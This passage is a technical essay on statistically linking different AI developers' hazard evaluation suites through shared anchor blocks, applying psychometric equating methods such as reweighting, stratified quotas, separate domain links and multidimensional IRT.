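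Hazard suites also mix formats. A biology domain might contain both multiple-choice questions about virology and long tasks in which a model plans laboratory work. The short questions are much easier to share and cheaper to run, so they are the most likely to end up in the anchor. But the four-ability extension of Epoch's index assigned long agentic tasks and older question-answering benchmarks to separate abilities, which suggests that a developer's lead on one format may not predict its lead on the other well. The content table should have separate rows for the two formats in any domain that contains plenty of both.

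Cao's single-ability fit also became less accurate as the test became more multidimensional. The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it fit a single-ability model to many benchmarks, so they may lose accuracy in the same way when developers' models have different profiles.

### Two tests with different content

The studies described so far linked forms of the same test, except for the simulation by Dorans and colleagues, which had no anchor. Lin and colleagues studied a case much closer to that of two hazard suites. Their tests each measured several abilities and differed in content structure. The groups differed in ability, and the anchors varied in content and length. Lin and Dorans had run a similar simulation in 2010 with equivalent groups, where content bias is unlikely to appear.

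Lin and colleagues compared three linear methods, which differ in how they turn a gap on the anchor into a gap on the full test:

- The Tucker method, which is based on regression, multiplies the gap by r × S_Y/S_A, where r is the correlation between the test and the anchor, and S_Y and S_A are their standard deviations.
- Chained linear linking multiplies it by S_Y/S_A.
- The Levine method uses the spreads that would remain without measurement error, so in effect it multiplies the gap by S_Y/S_A × √(R_Y/R_A), where R_Y and R_A are the reliabilities of the test and the anchor.

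Suppose the test and the anchor have equal spreads, reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.75 respectively, and a correlation of 0.82. A 10-point gap on the anchor becomes 8.2 points under Tucker, 10 under chained linking and about 11 under Levine. A content error of 3.25 points becomes about 2.7, 3.25 and 3.6 points respectively, so none of the methods removes it.

The factor r also helps explain the good results with random halves. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker's shortest blocks correlated at only 0.56 to 0.86 with the whole exam, so the Tucker method discounted the gaps on them. This was right because the true gap was practically zero. If two developers' models really differed, the same discount would hide part of the difference.

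Lin and colleagues concluded that tests with different content structures should not be equated at all, and that an inadequate anchor is likely to introduce additional bias. These conclusions correspond to two terms in the earlier algebra. The first is the difference between the suites, (w_Y − w_X)·δ, which remains whatever the anchor contains. The second is the anchor's own mismatch, (v − w_Y)·δ, which is added to the first and can be reduced by a better content mix.

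The groups and tests that Dorans and colleagues simulated give an idea of the sizes involved. Their 4:1 and 1:4 tests of two subjects had 80 questions each, and the middle group's lead over the lowest was 0.10 standard deviations larger in the second subject than in the first. Making every question 0.30 standard deviations harder lowered scores by a little over 4 points, so a lead of 0.10 is worth about 1.4 points. Suppose the lowest group takes the 4:1 test, the middle group takes the 1:4 test, and an anchor links them. The bias formula then gives these errors, in points out of 80:

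| Anchor's content (first subject : second) | Lowest group's scores, converted to the 1:4 test | Middle group's scores, converted to the 4:1 test |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 1:1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1:4 | 0 | +0.8 |
| First subject only | +1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second subject only | −0.3 | +1.1 |

In every row, the two errors add up to about 0.8 points. No anchor can remove that total, which corresponds to Lin and colleagues' first conclusion. The single-subject rows show the second conclusion, because one error in each is larger than any that a better-mixed anchor would cause.

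An error of 1.1 points out of 80 would matter to someone near a pass mark, but it is small because the middle group's leads in the two subjects differ by only 0.10 standard deviations, or less than 2 percentage points. AI models' leads can differ far more between domains. In CAISI's results, Claude Opus 4.8 trails GPT-5.5 by about 10 percentage points more in cyber than in science, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 37 more on a set of hacking challenges than in maths. An anchor with 80% of its weight in the wrong place produces an error of 1.4 percentage points for the simulated pupils, 8 for a 10-point difference, and about 30 for a 37-point difference.

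These comparisons are between single models, and averages over several models from each developer may be more even. Still, the educational studies probably understate the danger for AI suites, because they mostly concern people with broadly similar schooling or professional training.

Dorans and colleagues also linked the 4:1 test to one with a ratio of 3:2. This moves only 20% of the weight, while reversing the ratio moves 60%, but it affected the slope of the link more when the correlation between the abilities was 0.50. Tests with mirror-image ratios have equal spreads when both abilities vary equally, so the slope stays close to 1. A 3:2 test has a smaller spread than a 4:1 test because its two subjects average out more. By the variance formula, the slope from the 4:1 test to the 3:2 test is 0.95 with a correlation of 0.50, and almost exactly 1 with a correlation of 0.95. At the lower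 correlation, a person 25 points above average on the 4:1 test would be only about 24 above average on the 3:2 test. So the comparer can't judge the error for the strongest models solely from how much the suites' weights differ.

The three methods transfer badly to small groups of models. Dorans and colleagues simulated 100,000 test-takers per group, enough to estimate the correlations and standard deviations almost perfectly. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.80 between the anchor and the suite has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, so the Tucker factor could be almost anything in that range. Mean linking, which leaves the anchor gap as it is, is usually more sensible for a handful of models, even though it can't correct for differences in spread.

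Educational researchers have also proposed several methods that use more than one anchor. Moses, Deng and Zhang (2010), in *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test*, note a recurring concern behind this work that a link through one anchor is biased when the groups are extremely different, or when the anchor only weakly measures what the tests measure. Both conditions can easily arise with hazard suites, for example when a cyber anchor has to represent a persuasion domain.

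### A common misreading about difficulty

Sinharay and Holland (2007), in *Is It Necessary to Make Anchor Tests Mini-Versions*, concluded that the traditional restriction on an anchor's spread of difficulty can be relaxed. The anchors they studied already represented the tests' content, so despite the article's broad title, their results don't support a cyber-only block.

The traditional rule was that an anchor should be a miniature of the full test, with the same proportions of very easy and very hard questions. *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (Sinharay and Holland, 2006) found that anchors with a narrower spread of difficulty seemed to perform as well as a true miniature in both bias and standard error. *The Impact of Anchor Test Development on Equating Chains* (Antal, Proctor and Melican) describes the resulting advice, which is that the anchor's average difficulty should still equal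 the full test's, but its spread may differ.

This freedom is useful for hazard suites, because tasks that every model solves or every model fails waste an anchor's limited space. If a suite's cyber tasks range from trivial to almost impossible, the anchor's cyber tasks can all come from the middle of that range. However, removing only the hardest tasks would lower the anchor's average difficulty, which should still match the suite's.

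An anchor's average difficulty matters a good deal. In Cao's simulation, anchors that didn't match the test statistically caused larger and more systematic errors than anchors that didn't match it in content or format, at every level of multidimensionality. When a suite's domains differ in difficulty, it is safest to match the average within each domain, because an anchor with hard biology tasks and easy cyber tasks could have the right overall average and still shrink the biology gap.

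### National questions inside state tests

The closest precedent in public policy is the American plan to place national questions inside the states' own tests. In *Embedding Questions* (1999), the National Research Council advised against this, at least for individual pupils' scores, wherever the tests differed substantially in content or administration. The council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) gives the technical reason, which is that an anchor can validly link tests only if it has the same content as they do. If two states' tests differ in content, no set of questions can match both, and every additional state makes a good compromise harder to find. A block shared by four or five AI developers would face the same difficulty.

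Schools may also have focused on what their own state's test covered. Pupils would then tend to be strongest in the areas which that test weighted most heavily, so the domain gaps would line up with the differences in weights and the errors would be less likely to cancel out.

The same could happen with AI. A developer whose models are unusually good at cyber has a reason to write many cyber tasks, because it expects the danger there. In the earlier worked example, developer 1's models lead in cyber and its suite has twice as much cyber as developer 2's. Whichever developer supplies the anchor's mix gets linked scores that are 3.25 points too high. Because these are hazard scores, its models look more dangerous than they are by the other developer's standard.

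The Council's preferred remedy, giving everyone the complete test, is more practical for AI than it was for schools because testing models takes no time away from lessons. The obstacles are the cost of computing for long tasks and the need for developers to agree to give someone access to both the models and the tasks.

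## Choosing the mix of one common anchor block

Developers who want comparable total scores but can't run every model on every suite may have to agree on one anchor block to include in all their suites. No mix of domains is right for two suites with different content, so the developers have to decide how large the errors will be and whose scores those errors will affect.

### Five mixes for two suites

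In the running example, developer 1's models lead developer 2's by 3.25 points on suite X's content and tie with them on suite Y's. If every model took every task, developer 1's models would average 48% on Y and developer 2's would average 45.75% on X. The table shows how far mean linking's estimates are from these two averages under five anchor mixes, the last of them an invented outside standard.

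| Anchor mix (biology / cyber / autonomy / persuasion) | Gap on the anchor | Error in developer 1's scores on Y's scale | Error in developer 2's scores on X's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X (40 / 40 / 15 / 5) | 3.25 | +3.25 | 0 |
| Copy of Y (20 / 20 / 40 / 20) | 0 | 0 | +3.25 |
| Equal shares (25 / 25 / 25 / 25) | 1.25 | +1.25 | +2.00 |
| Midpoint of X and Y (30 / 30 / 27.5 / 12.5) | 1.625 | +1.625 | +1.625 |
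| Outside standard (50 / 10 / 30 / 10) | −0.5 | −0.5 | +3.75 |

As before, no mix removes both errors. They add up to 3.25 points in every row.

Copying one suite's mix is the best choice if all the conversions go one way. If the only question is whether other developers' models would cross a threshold on suite Y, the anchor should have Y's mix. Each link into Y is then free of mismatch bias, whatever the domain gaps are and however many developers take part. The drawback is that everyone's models are judged by developer 2's view of how much each domain matters.

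Equal shares are arbitrary because they depend on how someone drew up the list of domains. If the comparer splits cyber into vulnerability discovery and exploit development, five equal shares give cyber 40% of the block, and the gap rises from 1.25 to 3 points (assuming developer 1's models lead by 10 points in both skills). Professional exams have the same problem. Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker point out that one committee may divide an occupation into four areas and another into six.

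The midpoint splits the error evenly whatever the domain gaps turn out to be, so it favors neither developer. But an even split doesn't make the errors cancel, and in this example each developer's models look 1.6 points more dangerous than they are by the other developer's standard.

An outside standard can be worse for linking than any compromise between the suites, as the last row shows, because nobody designed it to resemble either suite. But its anchor score is meaningful without any linking. If a public body has decided that biology should get half the weight, a half-point lead for developer 2's models on the standard mix is worth publishing in its own right.

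### Three or more developers

With three developers, six conversions must be accurate, two for each pair. Suppose developer 3's suite Z is 60% biology, 20% cyber, 10% autonomy and 10% persuasion, and developer 3's models score an average of 60% in biology, 40% in cyber, 40% in autonomy and 60% in persuasion. These models lead both rivals' models by 10 points in biology, the domain that suite Z weights most heavily.

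For each pair of developers, the leads on their two suites differ by a fixed amount, and no anchor can bring the larger of the two errors below half that amount. The difference is 3.25 points for developers 1 and 2, 4 points for developers 1 and 3, and 5.5 points for developers 2 and 3. The worst error therefore can't be smaller than 2.75 points, and a mix halfway between Y and Z achieves that. In this case, the comparer can find the best mix by taking the midpoint between the suites of the pair with the largest difference. In other cases, a different pair may have a larger error at that midpoint, and the comparer has to find the best mix numerically by solving a small linear-programming problem.

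The difficulty is that the fixed amounts depend on the domain gaps. If developer 3's models had no lead in biology, the amounts would be 3.25, 2 and 1.5 points, and the best mix would be halfway between X and Y. The largest of the six errors under each assumption is:

| Anchor mix | Developer 3 leads by 10 points in biology | No lead in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway between X and Y | 4.0 | 1.6 |
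| Halfway between Y and Z | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Average of all three suites | 2.9 | 1.7 |

A comparer who guesses wrong about biology loses about a point. The plain average of the three mixes requires no guess and comes within 0.2 points of the best mix under both assumptions, though it is never quite the best. It works less well when several suites are nearly identical and one is very different, because the average is then far from that one.

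### Quotas and reweighting

A stratified anchor block has a fixed number of tasks, or quota, from each domain, so its mix doesn't depend on chance. A random draw of 40 tasks from a large pool that is a quarter cyber could easily contain anywhere from 5 to 15 cyber tasks. But quotas only set the anchor's mix, v. With 10 tasks from each domain, v is 25% for each domain, and the bias formula gives the same errors as before for equal shares.

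Quotas become much more useful if the comparer also reweights the results. Instead of counting all the anchor tasks equally, the comparer calculates the gap on the anchor separately for each domain, written a_d, and combines these gaps with the weights of the suite whose scale is the target:

lead for converting to Y's scale = Σ w_Y,d a_d

lead for converting to X's scale = Σ w_X,d a_d

With 10 tasks per domain, each autonomy task then counts for 4% of the anchor score when the target is Y, but 1.5% when the target is X. Testing programs routinely use weights like these. Moses gives the example of the Advanced Placement exams, which weight multiple-choice and written questions so that each part contributes the intended number of points.

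In the running example, the weighted lead is 0 for Y and 3.25 for X, so both conversions are correct. Reweighting removes the extra bias that, according to Lin and colleagues, an inadequate anchor is likely to add. It also corrects for rounding. In one of Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker's exams, a nine-question block had only one question from a domain that should have had 2.8. Giving that question a weight of 2.8 would have restored the balance, but not the precision that more questions would have given.

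Reweighting also helps when a suite changes. A developer that raises cyber from 20% to 30% of its suite only has to change the weights, as long as the block has enough cyber tasks. By contrast, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker note that a program that requires strictly proportional anchors must set a new base scale whenever it adjusts its content areas.

Reweighting has two limits. First, if the anchor's cyber tasks are all about exploit development and the suite's are not, the cyber gap itself is wrong, and no domain weight will correct it. Second, the two totals still measure different things. A score of 49% on X converts to 48% on Y's scale, but converting that 48% back to X's scale gives 45.75%. This 3.25-point loss violates one of the basic requirements for equating. Dorans and colleagues would call each conversion a concordance, a link between different tests that holds for a particular group.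 The comparer should publish both leads and say which suite's content each one refers to, since "developer 1 leads by 3.25 points" and "the developers are level" are both correct.

### What reweighting costs in precision

Reweighting makes the result depend more on some tasks than on others, which increases the random error. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of σ_d in domain d, and the block has n_d tasks from that domain, the standard error of the weighted gap is

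√(Σ w_d² σ_d² / n_d)

Suppose the block has 40 tasks and the standard deviation is 20 points in every domain. With 10 tasks per domain, the squared weights add up to 0.345 for X and 0.28 for Y, so the standard errors are 20 × √0.0345 = 3.71 points and 20 × √0.028 = 3.35 points. If the quotas are proportional to the target's weights, the standard error is 20/√40 = 3.16 points, but one block can't be proportional to both suites:

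| Tasks in biology / cyber / autonomy / persuasion | Standard error with X's weights | Standard error with Y's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 / 6 / 2 (X's proportions) | 3.16 | 4.55 |
| 8 / 8 / 16 / 8 (Y's proportions) | 4.09 | 3.16 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 12 / 12 / 11 / 5 (midpoint) | 3.42 | 3.42 |

The midpoint is again the even-handed choice, because quotas set there give the same standard error in both directions when the standard deviations are equal. Since reweighting has removed the mismatch bias, a poor choice of quotas now only reduces precision.

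Reweighting brings only a modest gain when the block is small. With 40 tasks, the midpoint block has a standard error of 3.16 points and a bias of 1.625 points before reweighting, for a typical total error of 3.6 points. Reweighting reduces this to 3.4. With 400 tasks in the same proportions, reweighting reduces the total error from 1.9 points to 1.1, because bias makes up more of the error in a larger block. Reweighting is still worth doing with 40 tasks, because it takes almost no effort and the domain gaps may be much wider than in this example.

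A domain with 10 tasks has a standard error of 20/√10 = 6.3 points, so a block that is adequate for totals gives only an imprecise estimate for any one domain. If the developers also want a separate link for each domain, equal quotas make sense, because X's proportions would leave persuasion with two tasks and a standard error of 14 points. But *Stratified Sampling*, a set of lecture notes, warns that choosing sample sizes for precision within each group makes the overall average less precise.

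### Dividing the tasks when one mix is the target

If all the scores will be converted to one scale, there is an exact rule for dividing a fixed number of tasks. It comes from survey sampling, and *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) traces it to Tchuprov in 1923 and Neyman in 1934. In the form that Zuev (2013) gives in his lecture notes, with n tasks in total, domain d should get

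n_d = n × w_d σ_d / Σ w_j σ_j

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the domains. A domain gets more tasks if it has a large weight in the target suite or if the gap varies a lot from task to task. When the standard deviations are equal, the quotas are simply proportional to the weights.

Suppose the target is Y and a pilot finds standard deviations of 15 points in biology, 30 in cyber, 20 in autonomy and 10 in persuasion. The rule divides 40 tasks into roughly 6, 13, 17 and 4, instead of 8, 8, 16 and 8. Moving these six tasks lowers the standard error only from 3.2 points to 3.0. Quotas halfway between the two sets would get most of that benefit. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study from Statistics Canada, describes halfway as the usual compromise and proves that precision changes very little near the best allocation. Halfway is also safer than following the pilot's standard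 deviations exactly, because they are rough estimates.

Tasks differ in cost too. *Optimum Allocation* (2024), another set of lecture notes, treats the total cost of a survey as a fixed sum plus a price for each unit sampled. The best quotas for a given budget are then proportional to w_d σ_d / √c_d, where c_d is the cost of one task. If an autonomy task costs four times as much as any other task and the standard deviations are equal, dividing by √c_d halves autonomy's 40% weight in Y, so every domain gets the same quota. The budget for 8, 8, 16 and 8 tasks then pays for 12 or 13 in each domain, and the standard error falls from 3.2 points to 3.0.

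### When a domain has no usable tasks

Reweighting needs at least a few tasks in every domain, and persuasion may have none that all the developers accept. Dropping persuasion and scaling up the other weights assumes that the persuasion gap equals the average gap elsewhere. The resulting error is persuasion's weight times the difference between those two gaps. Suppose developer 1's models lead by 10 points in persuasion. On suite Y, where persuasion has a weight of 20% and the other domains average out to a gap of zero, the link understates the lead by 2 points. On suite X, where persuasion's weight is 5%, the error is 0.3 points.

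Errors of this kind occur in real exams. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied a teacher licensing exam in which multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the score and written answers 30%. Scores on the two parts correlated at about 0.70. An anchor without written questions produced an error of more than half a point on a test scored out of about 113. Liao and colleagues also cite a study by Kim, Walker and McHale (2010) in which written answers made up two thirds of the score. In that study, an anchor without written questions produced roughly three times the error of an anchor that included them and was graded consistently.

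That last condition is important. When Liao and colleagues included the written questions but kept the old grades for the earlier candidates, the link was worse for most candidates than when they left those questions out. The graders' standards had shifted between the two sittings, and the shift was mistaken for a difference in ability. The remedy was to mix about 500 of the earlier candidates' answers in with the new ones and have the same graders mark them all. Persuasion tasks often need a judge too, so if each developer grades its own models' answers, a persuasion quota could do more harm than leaving persuasion out of the block.

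### Who should set the mix

If nobody reweights, every change to the mix moves the two developers' linked scores in opposite directions. Moving a tenth of the block from autonomy to cyber adds 0.10 × (10 + 5) = 1.5 points to the anchor gap. An anchor of only autonomy tasks would put developer 1's average model at 43% on Y's scale, and one of only cyber tasks would put it at 58%. If developer 2 requires extra safeguards at 50%, the mix can determine whether developer 1's average model appears to need them.

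A developer that knows the domain gaps will therefore argue for the domains where its models do worst if it wants them to look safe, and for those where they do best if it wants them to look capable. Either position can be defended, because there are good reasons to give more weight to any of the four domains. The best protection is to settle the mix before anyone sees results for the models. The published plan should include the list of domains, the rule for assigning tasks, the quotas, both sets of weights, and a rule for replacing faulty tasks. Without a replacement rule, someone could change the mix afterwards by finding faults mainly in the cyber tasks.

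The suites' own weights need a cut-off date too. If developer 2 moved 10% of suite Y from autonomy to cyber, developer 1's lead on Y would rise from zero to 1.5 points even with a perfectly reweighted anchor. Nominal weights suit this purpose because a developer can declare them in advance, while nobody can calculate effective weights until the results are in. The domain gaps are also unknown until then, so if several developers want the mix with the smallest worst-case error, they should estimate the gaps from older models or use the plain average of their suites.

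Educational testing has several ways of deciding what goes into a test. Moses describes admissions tests that testing companies develop themselves, school tests that follow curriculum standards adopted by policymakers, and licensing exams whose content reflects extensive advice from practitioners. He also quotes Lindquist's 1953 view that educational objectives are "handed down" by "agents of society", and that the test constructor's job is to follow them as exactly as possible. If AI developers set the mix alone, they would be choosing the content of their own test, which test-takers do not do under any of these arrangements.

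Developers have a strong claim to help choose the mix, because they know their tasks and threat models best and are more likely to run a block they helped to design. With two developers of similar standing, the midpoint between their preferred mixes is an obvious compromise. But developers will find it easiest to agree on the tasks they already share, which are mostly about cyber, and a company that joins later has to accept a mix negotiated without it.

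An independent testing institute has less at stake in the ranking. If it tests several companies' models, it can also see how the gaps vary across domains, so it is the best placed to set quotas and check that the tasks are typical. But it may favour the domains it knows best, and it depends on the developers for access. It also has no special authority to decide how much a biological risk should count relative to a cyber one.

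A regulator has that authority, or can get it from a legislature, and can require every developer to run the block. But its mix may go out of date, because developers have revised their frameworks repeatedly and a formal rule usually takes longer to change. Companies that know which weights would suit them are also likely to lobby the regulator over the mix.

Different bodies can decide how much each hazard counts and how many tasks each domain gets. If there is to be one official total, a regulator or another public body should set the hazard weights, because they reflect a judgment about public priorities. The number of tasks per domain is a technical question that an institute can settle, with comments from developers before testing starts. If the only purpose is to convert scores between existing suites, no official mix is needed, because results can be reweighted using the suites' own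 weights.

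## Linking each domain separately and combining the results

Reweighting an anchor block corrects the link between two total scores, but a total doesn't show which hazards a model is good at. Anyone comparing the suites can keep that information by linking the domains one at a time and adding up the results only if somebody needs a total.

### The procedure

1. Give each domain its own anchor block, with tasks typical of that domain in both suites. Run every developer's models on all the blocks under the same conditions.
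2. Link each domain through its own block. With mean linking, a developer 1 model's score x_d in domain d becomes x_d − M_X1,d + M_Y2,d + a_d. Here M_X1,d and M_Y2,d are the two developers' averages on their own tasks in the domain, and a_d is developer 1's lead on the domain's anchor block.
3. Publish the linked scores as a profile, with one number and one margin of error for each domain.
4. If anyone needs a total, state one set of weights and apply it to every developer's linked scores.

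Step 2 doesn't use the suites' domain weights. A cyber block and suite Y's cyber tasks are both 100% cyber, so the mismatch term in the bias formula is zero whether cyber makes up 20% of the suite or 60%. The only remaining content error is ε_d, which arises when the anchor tasks aren't typical of their domain.

In the running example, developer 1's leads in biology, cyber, autonomy and persuasion are (0, 10, −5, 0). Averaged with Y's weights, the four links put developer 1's models at 48% on Y's scale, the same as a single block reweighted to Y's mix. The two methods differ when it comes to individual models. Take two developer 1 models that are average in everything except one domain:

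| Developer 1 model | Total on X | Y score from one link of totals | Y score from four domain links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points above average in cyber | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| 10 points above average in autonomy | 50.5% | 49.5% | 52% |

The last column is correct, because suite Y gives cyber a weight of 20% and autonomy 40%. The link of totals puts the two models in the wrong order because it uses only each model's total on X. If developer 2 requires extra safeguards at 50%, the model that is strong in autonomy would not get them under the link of totals.

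### Why raw domain scores aren't enough

Step 2 is needed even when each developer's percentages are published by domain, because raw percentages depend on both the models' ability and the difficulty of the tasks. They can therefore make a developer's weaker domain look like its stronger one.

Lim and Lee (2016), in *Subscore Equating and Reporting*, compared candidates' profiles before and after linking each content area separately. They used the multiple-choice parts of a French test with two content areas and a physics test with six. Linking reversed the stronger and weaker areas for more than 13% of the French candidates. One candidate's scores of 73% in reading and 74% in listening, for example, became 78% and 75%. In physics, linking changed the order of the six areas for about 92% of candidates and the best area for about 30%.

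The physics figure is extreme partly because nobody designed that test to report separate areas, and some areas had only three or four questions. But hazard suites aren't written to match each other domain by domain either. Lim and Lee also found that ten linking methods mostly gave similar results, so whether to link at all mattered more than which method was used.

### Totals under stated weights

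With a linked profile, a total takes one line of arithmetic. In the example, biology and persuasion have gaps of zero, so developer 1's lead is 10 times the cyber weight minus 5 times the autonomy weight.

| Weights (biology / cyber / autonomy / persuasion) | Developer 1's average | Developer 2's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite X's (40 / 40 / 15 / 5) | 49% | 45.75% | 3.25 |
| Suite Y's (20 / 20 / 40 / 20) | 48% | 48% | 0 |
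| Equal (25 / 25 / 25 / 25) | 50% | 48.75% | 1.25 |

Developer 2 leads only if autonomy gets more than twice the weight of cyber. Reporting this condition is more useful than reporting any of the three totals, because readers can decide whether they would weight the two hazards that way. The comparer can also publish a range for the gap, which runs from −1 to 3.5 points if reasonable people would give each domain between 10% and 40% of the weight.

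Weights can also be chosen statistically to make the total as reliable as possible. Moses lists this option but notes that such weights depend on the sample and are harder to explain to test-takers. They could be perverse for a hazard total. If graders often disagree about persuasion tasks, the formula would tend to give persuasion a low weight, regardless of how dangerous persuasion is.

All the linked scores must be expressed in terms of the same suite's tasks before they are added. Even then, a point in cyber doesn't represent the same amount of danger as a point in autonomy. The weights have to reflect a judgment about how much danger a point in each domain represents, which the anchor tasks can't provide.

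### Profiles, thresholds and the case for a total

Developers mostly make decisions one domain at a time, so a profile suits their needs. Suppose developer 2 requires extra cyber safeguards for models that solve at least 45% of its cyber tasks. Developer 1's average model would solve 50% of them and developer 2's solves 40%, so only developer 1's model needs the safeguards. The two developers have identical totals under Y's weights, so the totals would not show this difference.

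There is still a reasonable case for a total. A model that sits just under all four thresholds may deserve more attention than one that is just over a single threshold and weak elsewhere, and a total could show this. A government office that can examine only three models in depth also needs some way to rank them. Totals are also less noisy than separate domain scores. With four separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is nearly one in five if the errors are independent.

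If one ability drove all the domains, a single link would be the sensible choice. *An Investigation of Subtest Score Equating Methods* (Shin, 2015) makes this point about educational tests and recommends separate links when the parts of a test are almost unrelated. For hazard suites, I think the profile should come first and the total second, because a reader can calculate any total from the profile but not the reverse.

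### Fewer tasks for each link

The main drawback of separate links is lower precision. A 40-task block split evenly leaves ten tasks per domain, so each domain gap has the 6.3-point standard error calculated earlier. The 95% interval for developer 1's 5-point deficit in autonomy would run from about −17 to +7. The comparer would need about 62 autonomy tasks to distinguish that deficit from zero.

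Testing programs have the same problem with short subtests, and some use information from the rest of the test to help. Puhan and Liang (2011), in *Equating Subscores Using Total Scaled Scores as an Anchor*, linked each subscore in two ways, through the questions it shared with the old form and through the total score. The shared questions worked better when they made up about half the subtest, but the total score worked better when they made up about a quarter, which is common practice. Shin also found that a total-score anchor could do better when the abilities were highly correlated.

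This advice can mislead developers whose models have different strengths. An equal-shares total puts developer 1's models ahead by 1.25 points. Using that lead to link the cyber domain would put those models' average on Y's cyber tasks at 41.25%, when they would score 50%.

A milder version mixes the two sources. *Equating of Subscores and Weighted Averages Under the NEAT Design* (Sinharay and Haberman, 2011) discusses reporting a weighted average of a subscore and the total score, which studies had found more accurate than the subscore alone. The next table applies this idea to the running example by moving each domain's estimated gap halfway towards the average gap of the four domains. The entries are typical total errors in points, combining bias and random error, and assume that the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points.

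| Domain | 10 tasks, own block only | 10 tasks, halfway to average | 40 tasks, own block only | 40 tasks, halfway to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 6.3 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Cyber | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Autonomy | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

With ten tasks, borrowing improves the biology estimates a lot but the cyber estimates hardly at all. With 40, it makes the cyber and autonomy estimates worse. It also understates the cyber lead, giving an average of 5.6 points instead of 10. Borrowing pulls the estimate of a developer's most unusual strength towards the middle, and that strength is what people most need to know about in a hazard comparison. The comparer should therefore publish the unborrowed estimates, even if the borrowed ones look tidier.

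### When a suite leaves out a domain

If suite X had no persuasion tasks, there would be no persuasion scores to convert. An anchor block in another domain could not help, because a lead on cyber tasks does not establish a lead on persuasion tasks. The comparer can handle the gap in three ways.

Leaving the cell blank is honest, and readers who only want the profile lose little. Any total must then be given as a range. Under Y's weights the other three domains cancel out, so if developer 1's persuasion gap could be anywhere from −20 to +20 points, its total lead could be from −4 to +4.

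Running the persuasion anchor block on developer 1's models shows how far they are ahead of or behind developer 2's models on the shared tasks. Adding this difference to developer 2's average on Y's persuasion tasks gives an estimate of how developer 1's models would do there. The block gives much weaker evidence about any single model, because a score of six tasks out of ten has a standard error of about 15 points and there is no larger set of persuasion tasks to supplement it. The comparer should mark the result as coming from the anchor alone.

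Imputation means predicting the missing scores from the other domains. If the comparer filled in persuasion with the average of developer 1's other three gaps, the result would be a lead of 1.7 points. That is close to the true value of zero in the example, but only by luck, because the observed scores would be the same if the true lead were 10 points. *A Critical View on the NEAT Equating Design* (2022) calls this an identifiability problem and argues that it affects the anchor design in general. The problem is worse when a whole domain is missing, since developer 1's models have no persuasion results at all.

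So developers that leave out persuasion should at least run the anchor block. If they refuse, it is better to leave the score blank and report a range than to impute a score, because an imputed score in a table looks like a measurement.

### The same mismatch among subskills

Linking each domain separately removes the bias from domain weights, but suites can also differ in their mix of tasks within a domain. Suppose developer 1's 10-point cyber lead is the average of a 16-point lead in exploit development and a 4-point lead in vulnerability discovery. Suite X's cyber tasks are three quarters exploit development, Suite Y's are three quarters vulnerability discovery, and the cyber anchor block is split evenly between the two.

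- On X's cyber tasks, the lead is 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 4 = 13 points.
- On Y's cyber tasks, it is 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7 points.
- On the anchor block, it is 10 points.

The anchor is 3 points too low for X and 3 points too high for Y. This is the original problem again, with subskills in place of domains, and no single block can be right for both suites. The error affects a suite's total less, because it is multiplied by the domain's weight. If cyber is 20% of suite Y, a 3-point error in the cyber link changes the total by 0.6 points. But a cyber threshold applies to the cyber score, where the error is still 3 points.

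*Multidimensionality and the Equating of a Mixed-format*, by Sykes and colleagues, reports the errors that different anchors produced on a real mathematics examination. The two anchors that leaned towards one dimension gave errors of 13% and 7% of a standard deviation, and the balanced anchor gave 5%. Bias made up a substantial part of the larger errors.

The comparer could split cyber into discovery and exploit development, then split exploit development by type of software, and so on. Dorans and colleagues point out that every question measures something no other question does, so in principle there are at least as many dimensions as questions. They add that this needn't be a problem, because two scores can measure the same thing even if that thing is a mixture. If both suites' cyber tasks were half discovery and half exploit development, an anchor block with the same mix would link them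 without splitting cyber.

Splitting is therefore worth considering only where the suites' mixes differ, and a split has to remove more error than it adds. To link into Y, the comparer would estimate the two subskill leads separately and weight them 25 to 75. That removes the 3-point bias, but makes the result depend more heavily on the discovery tasks. With a standard deviation of 20 points within each subskill, the typical total errors are:

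| Cyber anchor tasks (half from each subskill) | Without the split | With the split |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Dividing should stop when a split would add more variance than the squared bias it would remove. Here the break-even point is about 11 tasks. The comparer won't know the bias exactly, but the earlier upper limit for domains also applies to subskills, and it gives 0.25 × 12 = 3 points in this case.

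### Tasks that need two domains

Splitting the long network attacks evenly between cyber and autonomy works for calculating domain weights but less well for linking, because a failed attack doesn't show which skill the model lacked.

If there are enough of these tasks, they can have their own row and anchor block. Otherwise the comparer has to put them in one domain and use the same rule for both suites and the anchor. Consistency matters more than which domain is chosen. Ricker (2007), in *The Consequences of Multidimensionality to IRT Equating Outcomes*, simulated pairs of 68-question forms in which some questions also measured a second ability. One-ability IRT linking worked best when such questions were among both the shared and the unshared ones, and worst when they were only among the shared ones. Similarly, a cyber anchor block full of long network attacks would be a bad link between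 two suites of short cyber exercises.

### Estimating all the abilities at once

Multidimensional IRT is the main alternative to separate links. Kim, in *Module 29*, a training course on the method, presents it as a remedy for tests where the assumption of a single ability is untenable. Each model gets several abilities, one for each domain, and one fit estimates them all from all the tasks. In the usual version, with four domains, a model solves a task with probability

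P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_1θ_1 + a_2θ_2 + a_3θ_3 + a_4θ_4 + k)))

where θ_1 to θ_4 are the model's abilities, a_1 to a_4 show how much the task depends on each of them, and k is how easy the task is. A pure cyber task has a positive value for cyber and zeros elsewhere. A long network attack has positive values for both cyber and autonomy, so nobody has to decide which domain it belongs to.

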